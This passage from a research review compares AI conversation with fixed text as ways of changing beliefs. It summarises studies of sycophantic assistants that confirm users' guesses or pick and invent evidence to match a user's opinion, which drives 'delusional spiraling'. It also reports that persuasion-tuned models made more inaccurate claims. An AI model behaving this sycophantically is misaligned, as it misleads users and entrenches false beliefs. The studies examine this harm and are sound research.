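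*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically how a sycophantic assistant could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone has seen some evidence *d*₀ and gives each possible explanation *h* the probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). They tell the assistant the explanation they favour, *h\**, and ask for more evidence. An impartial assistant ignores *h\** and takes its examples from the real world. After enough examples, the person becomes nearly certain of the true explanation, provided it was among those they considered.

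A sycophantic assistant instead gives an example *d*₁ of the kind that *h\** would produce. If the person treats it as independent evidence, the reasoning is circular. Averaged over all the explanations people might favour and all the examples they might receive, their beliefs don't move:

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Each person nevertheless becomes increasingly certain of their own *h\**. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, if 30 favour the truth and 70 favour a mistake, the assistant makes everyone more certain and leaves about 70 wrong.

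Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with another puzzle by Peter Wason, who also devised the card task. Participants tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.1, then gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule. The assistant chose this sequence differently for each group.

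| How the assistant chose the next sequence | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both the true rule and the guess "increases by two", so it can't show the participant that the guess is too narrow. Participants who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions to agree, did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. In a fifth group, where the assistant had instructions to praise participants and validate their thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

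The group with the prepared list is the closest to a static design, because nothing those participants typed affected which numbers came next. In this task, they found the rule five times as often as the people with the ordinary chatbot, which responded to what participants typed.

The result has some limits. About 16% of the group with the prepared list gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the assistant confirmed, so the confidence figures may not be fully comparable. In Wason's original puzzle, people proposed their own sequences and learned whether they fitted the rule. Here the assistant supplied the sequences, so participants lost the most obvious way to question the assistant.

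Agreement can also influence people without a conversation if the text is tailored to the reader's side of a question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both formats in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one study, 804 people read about a hypothetical dispute and then a single AI reply, which either endorsed the user's behaviour or agreed with most people that the user was in the wrong. In another, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a live assistant for eight rounds. Sycophancy made people feel more in the right in both studies. The estimated effect was 2.07 for the single reply and 1.03 for the conversation.

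The single reply had twice the effect, which is some evidence against the view that agreement needs many turns to cause harm. But the two figures don't show the effect of format alone, because people know far more about their own quarrels than about an invented one and probably have firmer opinions about them.

In the first of these studies, the non-sycophantic replies disagreed with people's views. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from disagreement lowering people's confidence rather than agreement raising it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

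The choice of assistant also matters. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. But the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that study. The shifts came from models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

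### How true statements can feed a delusion

In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite almost 300 documented cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. They built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could produce such "delusional spiraling" in a user who reasons perfectly.

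The user and the assistant in the model discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each turn has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and voices the opposite view 30% of the time.
2. The assistant privately collects two facts, such as news reports. Because vaccines are in fact safe, each report has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If they were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
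3. The assistant passes on one report. With probability π it is sycophantic and picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two reports at random and describes it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the assistant always chooses at random and tells the truth. The next turn then begins.

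Chandra and colleagues started each user at 50% confidence and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 turns for each value of π. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial assistant. It happened in half of the conversations with an assistant that was sycophantic in every turn, and even at π = 0.1 it happened significantly more often than with the impartial assistant.

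They also simulated an assistant that made up reports just as often but chose them at random, whatever the user had said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level above zero. Both assistants give false information, but only the sycophantic one amplifies the user's own opinion, which then shapes what the user says next.

The researchers then allowed the sycophantic assistant to choose only between the two true reports. This made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as π increased. A short calculation with the model's numbers shows why. Suppose the assistant is sycophantic in every turn. When the user voices the fear that vaccines are dangerous, the assistant needs just one alarming report out of two, and the chance of having one is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. A report chosen at random would be alarming only 40% of the time. When the user says that vaccines are safe,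 the chance of a reassuring report is 1 − (2/5)² = 84%. So if *p* is the user's current belief that vaccines are safe:

chance that the next report is reassuring = 0.84*p* + 0.36(1 − *p*) = 0.36 + 0.48*p*

At the start, *p* is 0.5 and the chance is 60%, the same as with an impartial assistant. Once *p* drops below about 0.29, the chance is less than half, so each turn is more likely to push the user away from the truth than towards it. Each alarming report multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. If the user sees three more alarming reports than reassuring ones, *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.23, which is below that threshold. With twelve more, the user becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, even though every report was true.

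Knowing about sycophancy reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who know that the assistant may be sycophantic and try to estimate from its replies how often it is. These users spiralled much less. When the assistant could invent reports, the risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial one for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher values the risk fell, because constant agreement was easy to notice. For these users, an assistant that selected true reports was more dangerous than one that invented reports, probably because selection is harder to detect. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but went on believing it.

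In the model, conversation deepens false beliefs when the assistant has no claim of its own to promote and follows the user's lead. This is narrower than the claim that conversation misleads people more than a fixed answer does, because the model compares a sycophantic assistant with an impartial one, and a misleading fixed answer isn't impartial. By the same arithmetic, a long fixed text that gave the alarming report whenever there was one would mislead more people than the sycophantic assistant, because it would also push readers who began by leaning towards the truth towards the false belief.

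The simulated user also can't consult anyone else and only voices opinions, never asking what was in the other report. The model therefore leaves out the kind of follow-up question that might protect people.

### Advice that agrees and still informs

The most serious evidence against the sycophancy argument comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what the stock market would do. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

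The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet the chats moved people away from their first leanings, and the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Participants also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts the researchers had asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chats to push people further apart.

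With the more sycophantic assistant, the 29-point difference grew to 59 points, and people's choices no longer differed measurably from those of people who had decided alone. The assistant's agreement therefore did pull people towards their first leanings, but in the ordinary chats the useful information outweighed this effect. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which makes it less likely that most people would stay for anything like the hundred turns in the simulations.

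The number puzzle probably gave the opposite result because participants received almost no evidence except the assistant's sequences. Once those fitted a participant's guess, nothing in the conversation could correct it. By contrast, an assistant giving investment advice can support someone's plan and still mention a risk they had overlooked. An assistant instructed to hide four failed trials is closer to the one in the puzzle, because it withholds the information that would change the person's mind.

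Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, and many of their tasks had no correct answer, so a changed decision doesn't necessarily mean that a false belief weakened. They also had no group that read a fixed page of advice, so reading the same arguments might have helped people just as much as the conversation did.

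## The case that content matters more than format

If a fixed page of advice would have helped Conlon and Schwardmann's participants as much as a chat did, the chat mattered only because it delivered arguments. Some researchers suspect the same of conversations with AI in general. They think people change their minds when they meet relevant facts and good reasons, so a fixed text with the same content should work nearly as well.

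Follow-up questions can still help. Someone who asks whether any trials of the supplement failed may well drop the false belief. But they would drop it because they learned about the four failed trials, and reading about those trials on a printed page would correct the belief too. By the same reasoning, a long chat with a misleading assistant does more harm than a short answer only if it contains more misleading material. The rapport and divided attention that Burgoon and colleagues expected to help a deceiver should add little to the harm.

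### Removing one ingredient at a time

The best evidence for this view comes from Costello and colleagues. They had found in 2024 that talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an unusually large amount, but it wasn't clear why. The reason could have been the AI's extensive knowledge of every theory, but it could also have been its long answers, apparent neutrality or friendliness, or the several chances people had to reply.

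*Just the Facts* removed one feature of the dialogue at a time and left the rest unchanged. If belief falls less without a feature, the effect depends on that feature; otherwise, the dialogue can work without it.

In the first experiment, 1,290 people described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. GPT-4 summarized each answer in one sentence, which participants rated at 81.8 out of 100 on average. They then chatted with GPT-4 for three rounds and rated the sentence again. The versions of the chat differed in the AI's instructions or in how the researchers introduced it.

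| Version of the dialogue | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Concise | The AI kept its replies as short as it could | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
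| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts version differed clearly from the standard one. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling. For example, it spoke of the heartache of the victims' families to someone who thought the US government had orchestrated the 9/11 attacks. No Facts conversations averaged 0.7 specific, checkable claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

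The AI didn't need long conversations to reduce belief. Conversations in the Concise version had about half as many words as the standard ones (588 vs. 1,226) and a third fewer factual claims, yet they reduced belief at least as much. They were also shorter than the No Facts conversations, so a lack of words doesn't explain why the No Facts version failed.

The experiment also bears on the idea that conversation persuades by creating rapport. Another model rated the AI's opening messages as much lower in rapport-building in the Concise and Just-the-Facts versions than in the standard one, yet the change in belief was no smaller. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues on elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they could not use facts.

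The No Facts result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the instructions barred the AI from reasoning as well as from using facts. When participants explained afterwards why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them, 24.1% of the explanations in the No Facts group complained that its replies were off topic or superficial, compared with 4.3% in the other groups. One participant wrote that "The AI didn't really address my questions". An AI that isn't allowed to reason has trouble responding to what people say, so this version may have weakened the back-and-forth as well as the evidence.

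Removing features one at a time can also hide the effects of features that substitute for each other. If either friendliness or apparent neutrality were enough to make people listen, removing only one would change nothing. The experiment could also reliably detect only large differences. Each comparison with the standard dialogue had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 to 7 points, more than half of the whole effect.

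### Tailored without being interactive

In the second experiment, 903 participants again described a theory and their reasons for believing it, this time to the newer model GPT-5.2. One group had the standard three-round dialogue, another read a single message and couldn't reply, and the control group chatted about an unrelated topic.

The AI had the same instructions for the single message as for the dialogue, except that it was told not to end with a question. It also had the same information, including the participant's rating and reasons. The message was therefore much like the AI's first reply in a dialogue.

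Comparing Costello's two formats separates tailoring from interaction, which usually come together. A chatbot can fit its arguments to a person because the person talks to it, so comparing a chat with a standard leaflet changes both. Suppose someone doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave. In both of Costello's formats, the AI could reply that a horizontal rod held the flag out. Only in the dialogue could the person object that this doesn't explain the missing stars in the photographs, and get a reply.

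| Group | People | Average fall in belief (points) | Of those who began above 50, share who ended below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 336 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single tailored message | 364 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Subtracting the control group's change leaves a fall of 13.2 points for the dialogue and 10.4 for the message. The message therefore had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Most of the effect didn't require people to reply.

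That doesn't show the two formats are equal. At the top of the interval, conversation adds nothing, and at the bottom it is about 70% more effective than the message. The interval even includes the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found in political persuasion, where conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short message.

The 2.8-point gap between the formats was not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size would detect a true gap that large only about four times in ten. The share of people who crossed the midpoint differed by about 6 percentage points between the formats, with a margin of error of roughly the same size, so the dialogue may well have had a larger effect.

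To show that two formats are equal for practical purposes, researchers need to decide in advance how large a gap they would ignore, then show that the whole interval for the gap falls within that limit. In this experiment, the interval ran from almost zero to 5.7 points in the dialogue's favour. The formats would count as equal only if researchers were willing to ignore a gap of nearly 6 points, which is over 40% of the dialogue's effect.

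The dialogues also contained more factual claims than the single messages, averaging 44.1 against 19.0. The extra claims might explain the whole 2.8-point gap without any contribution from the back-and-forth, which would support the view that content matters more than format. Comparing the dialogues with single messages that contain as many claims would test this. But the Concise version did no worse with fewer claims, so the extra claims may not have helped.

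The experiment also didn't include a message written for readers in general, so it can't show how much the tailoring contributed. This matters for the supplement example, where everyone in the static group reads the same answer. Costello's single message responded to reasons each participant had just written down, so it was more like an assistant's first reply to a detailed question than a web page.

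### Articles, chats and the same arguments

Three other experiments compare conversation with fixed text while trying to keep the arguments similar. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration or on politics in schools. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tried to protect American voters from false rumours shortly before the 2024 presidential election. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether arguments about immigration would move people's views towards the middle of the scale.

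| Experiment | Formats | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues: 1,862 people on immigration, 1,819 on schools | Generic message, tailored message, two kinds of six-turn chat | Attitude to the policy | Most formats moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for tailoring or conversation |
| Linegar and colleagues: 5,432 voters | Article (624 people) or scripted chatbot (4,808) | Agreement with false rumours, from 0 to 10 | Agreement was 0.32 points lower than in the control group, both formats combined; the formats performed comparably |
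| Walter: 847 people | Fixed text (277), AI chat (287), chat with another person (283) | Distance from the middle of a 7-point scale | No significant differences between formats; the fixed text had the largest average shift |

Argyle's experiment includes the generic message that Costello's lacked. GPT-4 had information about each participant's background, such as age, religion and party, both when it wrote the tailored message and when it argued with participants in a chat. Comparing the generic message with the tailored one therefore tests the effect of tailoring, and comparing the tailored message with this chat tests the effect of interaction. Neither tailoring nor interaction made a clear difference.

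This was a weaker kind of tailoring than Costello's, because it used people's age and party rather than their reasons for holding a belief. A message that answers those reasons might still beat a generic one.

The second kind of chat used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments. Argyle and colleagues had expected this format to be the most persuasive, but it was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect on attitudes. Like the No Facts version, it offered no new evidence, but this time the AI's task was to respond closely to what people said. The result is therefore some of the better evidence that interaction can't change attitudes much by itself.

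The researchers had a model summarise each text in one sentence to check that the formats made similar arguments, and the summaries overlapped heavily. But a one-sentence summary doesn't show how many facts a text contained. The experiment could also miss differences below about 1.5 percentage points. If a message shifts attitudes by 3 points and a conversation is 40% more persuasive, the difference is 1.2 points, which the experiment could miss.

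Linegar and colleagues came closer to testing false beliefs. They used prebunking, refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. GPT-4o wrote articles refuting rumours about dead people on the voter rolls or non-citizens swinging elections. A chatbot followed a script to take people through the same rumours and arguments, ask for their reactions and answer questions. A control group got AI material on other topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours.

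The control group agreed with the rumours about 0.19 points more after reading them than before, while those who had read or discussed the refutations agreed about 0.13 points less. About a week later, after the election, the groups still differed by 0.20 points.

The comparison between article and chatbot is much less certain, because the researchers assigned about 90% of participants to the chatbot. Their uncertainty for the whole sample implies a margin of error of roughly 0.33 points for this comparison, which is as large as the combined effect. Splitting the same 5,432 people evenly would have reduced the margin to about 0.21. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better, and they warn that the experiment could detect only large differences. The chatbot did have the larger estimated effect on trust in elections, which is a broader judgement than belief in a particular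 rumour.

People's belief in rumours on the topic their material hadn't covered also fell, by 0.48 points. This doesn't fit a simple account in which each fact corrects one belief. General information about election security may have applied to both topics, or the refutations may have made people warier of such rumours in general.

In Walter's experiment, the fixed text listed all ten arguments, five for each side of the debate. The AI had the same list but typically used only four of them in a chat, and the text produced the largest average shift. In Costello's second experiment, the dialogue contained more claims and had the larger effect. Both differences are in the direction the content view predicts, but neither was statistically significant, and half of Walter's ten arguments supported what the reader already thought.

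In the AI chats, however, people who were given more arguments tended to move less towards the middle. Walter suggests that the extra arguments contained little new and may have irritated people. The number of arguments wasn't randomly assigned, so it's also possible that the AI kept arguing with people who resisted.

Walter's participants enjoyed the AI chat more than the text and felt it addressed their individual concerns better, but it didn't change their beliefs any more than the text did. Belief change was correlated with learning something new and trusting the source, but not with enjoyment. These correlations don't prove causation, but they are a reason not to judge a format's effect on beliefs by how much people like it.

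This experiment had no untreated group, and Walter excluded everyone who started in the middle of the scale, so some of the movement within each group may be regression to the mean. This affects all three formats alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them. A more basic limit is that the middle of the scale isn't the correct answer about immigration, just as there is no correct attitude in Argyle's experiment. After a conversation, people might be more or less willing to revise a factual belief than a political preference.

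### What the same facts leave behind

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, controlled the facts more tightly. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, and paired each with a fact. One fact was that recycling aluminium saves up to 95% of the energy needed to make it new. Participants read an essay, talked with a chatbot or played a text-based adventure game on one of the two topics. Each essay covered all five facts on its topic, and nobody could finish the chat or the game until all five had appeared.

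The chatbot got the best ratings and made the topic seem more important to people. But people who played the game did better on a quiz 24 hours later than people who read the essay, even though they felt they had learned less.

This is a problem for the strongest form of the content view, in which the same facts have the same effect in any format. Format influenced how important the topic seemed and what people remembered a day later. If the same is true of misleading facts, two formats could produce equally strong false beliefs at first, but the beliefs from one format could last longer. An experiment that measures belief only once, just after the text or chat, would miss that difference. But the game asked people to play a character in a story, so its advantage may not extend to ordinary conversation with an assistant.

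### From accurate corrections to misleading answers

Most of this evidence comes from AI that corrected false beliefs or argued openly for a position, so applying it to misleading answers requires an inference. The main difficulty is that a follow-up question can undermine a misleading answer. An AI refuting an election rumour usually responds to questions with more evidence for the same conclusion, but an assistant questioned about the supplement may reveal four failed trials, which point to the opposite conclusion.

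Suppose, using the invented figures from the four-cell experiment, that 40% of people believe the supplement works after reading the misleading answer and 20% after reading the accurate one. In a conversation, 30% of participants get the assistant to reveal the failed trials. If only content matters, and those participants are otherwise like the rest, 20% of them will believe the false claim, compared with 40% of the others. False acceptance in the conversation will be:

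0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%

Conversation would then appear to reduce false beliefs by 6 percentage points, even though the interaction itself had no effect. The content view can therefore be right even if the two formats give different results. It predicts no difference only if the conversation adds neither information that the fixed answer left out nor more misleading claims.

The basic mechanism probably carries over to misleading answers. A reader who sees two favourable trials can't tell that four others are missing, so selected evidence may persuade for the same reasons as a fair summary. Also, not all the beliefs that Costello's AI argued against were false. In the second experiment, a web-searching model rated 73.4% of them false or mostly false, and 10.4% plausible or mostly true. Results for people with plausible or mostly true beliefs would be closer to the misleading case, but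 there were only about 94 of them across three conditions, so the results would be very imprecise.

The witness study offers some direct support, because moving the same misleading questions from a survey into a scripted chat made no clear difference to false memories. The generative chatbot caused more false memories, but it also added misleading content.

The inference is safest when the exchange is short and the assistant gives the same selected facts however people respond. A scripted chatbot comes close to this, as does a live assistant that answers every question by rephrasing its first answer. Researchers can check the transcripts to see whether any of the omitted facts came up and whether the assistant made new false claims.

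Substituting a fixed text for a conversation becomes unsafe when the assistant's content depends on what the user says. For example, no single fixed text can match a sycophantic assistant. Short experiments also can't show that a conversation lasting for weeks has no more effect than its individual messages would. Costello's dialogues had three turns and Argyle's chats had six, whereas Chandra and colleagues' simulated users often needed dozens of turns to become nearly certain of something false.

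People's existing beliefs could also change the result. Costello's participants were already convinced of a theory and could defend it, which gave the AI objections to answer. Someone who has never heard of the supplement may have no objections, so a single misleading answer could do most of the harm. Being able to ask questions might matter much more to someone who already suspects the manufacturer of hiding bad results.

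Yoked transcripts, in which other people read the participants' conversations, would provide the most direct test. The content view predicts that the same share of participants and readers will believe the false claim, even when a participant's question has led the assistant to mention the failed trials. If that share is about one third, each group would need about 700 people to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 5 percentage points. If clearly more participants than readers believed the claim, content could not explain the difference, because both groups saw the same words.

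## Why some comparisons find a large advantage for conversation

The strongest evidence that conversation persuades more than fixed text comes from a set of experiments on politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Most participants chatted with a model for two to ten turns, but some read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

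Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a message from the same model, an advantage of 41%. With GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. The messages therefore moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. With so many participants, chance is very unlikely to explain either gap.

The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read, so people who chatted probably saw many more arguments. That difference could explain the advantage for conversation, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the view that content matters more than format.

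### How much the extra claims could explain

Hackenburg and his co-authors gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or providing plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

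The researchers also counted the claims in each conversation that someone could check. Instructions that produced more of these claims also tended to persuade more, by 0.30 points for each additional claim. At that rate, the number of extra claims needed to cover GPT-4o's whole advantage in conversation is:

2.94 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 10 claims

For GPT-4.5 it is 12. A nine-minute conversation can easily contain ten more claims than a short message. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts.

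Most conversations contained far fewer claims, however, and the average across the experiments was 5.6. Even if the 200-word message had made no checkable claims, 5.6 claims would account for only 5.6 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7 points, a little over half of the gap. Extra claims could explain the whole gap only if the GPT-4o conversations contained many more claims than average.

The figure of 0.30 is also a correlation across instructions, so the calculation is only suggestive. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions did cause the differences in persuasion. But each instruction changed more than the number of claims. A model told to draw out someone's views before arguing, for example, makes fewer claims and also spends less of the conversation arguing its case. The calculation attributes the effects of all these changes to the number of claims.

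The Concise dialogues in *Just the Facts*, where the AI kept its replies short, give a reason to doubt the figure of 0.30 points per claim. Costello and colleagues counted an average of 17.7 claims in them, compared with 26.2 in the standard dialogues. At 0.30 points per claim, the Concise version should have done about 2.6 points worse. It did an estimated 2.7 points better. The interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better, which excludes a loss of 2.6. But conspiracy beliefs may respond to evidence differently from political opinions, and the AI may have kept its best points when it had to be brief.

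Tailoring seems at first to explain even less of the advantage. Some of Hackenburg's models received information about the participant in advance, such as the participant's first rating and the reasons for it. This personalization made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, about a seventh of GPT-4o's advantage in conversation.

But the 0.43-point difference comes from comparing conversations with other conversations. A model given no information about a participant at the start could still get their views from their first reply, so the difference measures the effect of having that information earlier. Tailoring could have a much larger effect when the alternative is a generic message. A fairer test of conversation would compare it with a fixed text that was also written using the participant's reasons, as Costello and colleagues did with the single message that kept most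 of the dialogue's effect.

For research on false beliefs, the accuracy of the extra claims matters as much as their number. The methods that made Hackenburg's models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation. Of these, 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

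The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Still, someone who hears seven false claims has more chances to believe one than someone who hears only one. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political positions, so we can't tell from their results how many of the false claims people came to believe.

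### Shorter chats and small samples

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, the live chatbot had much less opportunity to add arguments. Participants discussed five policy questions with it in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram, including whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. A second model shortened each of the chatbot's messages and rephrased it in the participant's style. Participants in the static group read one AI-written paragraph on each question.

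The live chat led people to change 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and the paragraphs 18.4%. With human partners, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%. These results are only weak evidence that format makes no difference, because each group had just 50 people, who gave 250 answers in total. The margin of error on the difference between the two AI groups is at least 7 percentage points. If the live chat had changed 41% more answers than the paragraphs, in line with Hackenburg's result for GPT-4o, it would have changed about 26% of answers. The experiment had at best an even chance of detecting a difference that large.

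The study also had no untreated group to show how many answers would have changed anyway. And because the researchers chose the AI's opinions at random, it often argued for what the participant already thought. Both problems would tend to hide a difference between the formats.

Combining studies should help with small samples, but the available meta-analysis didn't measure how much conversation adds to persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared AI with human persuaders and found no significant difference between eight tests of single messages and four of live exchanges. If conversation makes both AI and humans more persuasive by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, however large that amount is.

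### A textbook passage of the same length

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) removed one obvious inequality between conversation and fixed text by matching their length. It studied misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Its 375 participants rated 16 misconceptions from 0 to 100 and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. One group then discussed that belief for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given their explanation and told to refute the belief. Another group read a passage in the style of a cognitive science textbook. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic.

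Compared with the control group, the dialogue lowered belief by 36.6 points and the textbook passage by 26.8, almost three quarters as much. The difference of 9.8 points was statistically significant, with an interval from 3.0 to 16.5.

The passages were about as long as the dialogues, but everyone with the same misconception got the same passage, whatever their reasons for believing it. The passages also addressed the misconceptions indirectly, by explaining the accurate science, while the AI argued against them openly. A reader could learn how the brain works without ever seeing an answer to the brain scan or motivational speech that had convinced them. So the 9.8-point difference might come from the AI tailoring its arguments, from its more direct refutation or from participants having to reply. Corbett and Tangen suggest using yoked scripts to find out how much the interaction itself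 contributes.

When they surveyed people again, the dialogue's advantage over the passage was 12.2 points after ten days and 8.1 points after two months. The two-month difference was no longer significant (*p* ≈ 0.10), and they concluded that the two formats had converged.

The data give little support for this conclusion. An advantage of 8.1 points isn't much smaller than the original 9.8. Among people who completed every survey, the unadjusted averages differed by 9.9 points immediately and 9.4 points two months later. The interval for the two-month difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the gap might have closed or grown.

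### When only one format has a significant effect

The same mistake is easy to make when comparing formats at a single point in time. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the United States, India and Singapore that used real photographs with false captions. One photograph showed Amish people supporting the president at a 2020 parade in Ohio, but its caption claimed that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024.

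One group got links to sources without explanation, and another read a fact-check. A third talked with a chatbot that asked about the picture, the caption and the evidence in five steps before giving its verdict. The control group saw unrelated news. Participants then rated how true and how fake various items seemed, and the researchers converted these ratings into an accuracy score from 1 to 5.

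| Group | Average score | Difference from control | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.206 | | |
| Links | 3.219 | 0.013 | 0.650 |
| Written explanation | 3.234 | 0.028 | 0.312 |
| Chatbot | 3.268 | 0.062 | 0.023 |

Only the chatbot's effect was significant, which makes it tempting to conclude that the chatbot worked better than the written explanation. But each *p*-value comes from a comparison with the control group. To compare the formats, one has to subtract the explanation's average from the chatbot's:

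3.268 − 3.234 = 0.034

The published results imply a standard error of about 0.027 for this difference, so the margin of error is about 0.05. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.09. The chatbot may have had no advantage, or one three times as large as the explanation's estimated effect.

A significant effect in one format and a nonsignificant effect in the other are not enough to show that the formats differ. In a hypothetical comparison where both effects have the same standard error, an effect of 0.055 could be significant at the 0.05 level while an effect of 0.052 is not. The difference of 0.003 is too small to justify choosing one format over the other.

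The results also don't show that the chatbot and the explanation were equally good. In a second analysis, Jaidka and colleagues used each rating separately instead of averaging them for each person, and estimated an effect of 0.073 for the chatbot and 0.017 for the explanation. That gap of 0.056 is about twice its likely standard error, so a direct test might well find it significant. In Singapore, however, the explanation raised the average score by 0.086, more than the chatbot's 0.069.

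A week later, the chatbot group had lost 0.10 points relative to the control group (*p* = 0.09), while the other two groups had barely changed. Jaidka and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefits of a more engaging format fade faster. The relevant comparison is again between the chatbot and the explanation, whose changes differed by about 0.09, with a standard error of roughly 0.06. That difference could easily be chance. In India, on one version of the measure, the chatbot group showed a much clearer decline of 0.53 points, but the explanation group also declined by 0.26.

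In the Hebrew experiment, participants' confidence in their opinions rose significantly after live chats with the AI but not after reading its paragraphs. The researchers rightly went on to test whether the size of the increase depended on the format. The simpler statistical model, with the same increase for both formats, described the data better.

The formats in the three-country study may have had such similar effects because people in all three treatment groups saw each photograph's original caption and a link to its source article. For the Amish parade, the original caption is enough to show that the picture was taken in another state and another year. Willingness to share false claims also fell by nearly the same amount in each group, between 0.14 and 0.16 points on a five-point scale, so the chatbot's questions and explanations added little to the effect of the links on this measure.

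### A list of facts against an argument

A fixed text did far worse than a conversation in two experiments on new conspiracy theories, which Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran the first within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analyzed data from 462 people who suspected a conspiracy in the first case and 1,042 in the second.

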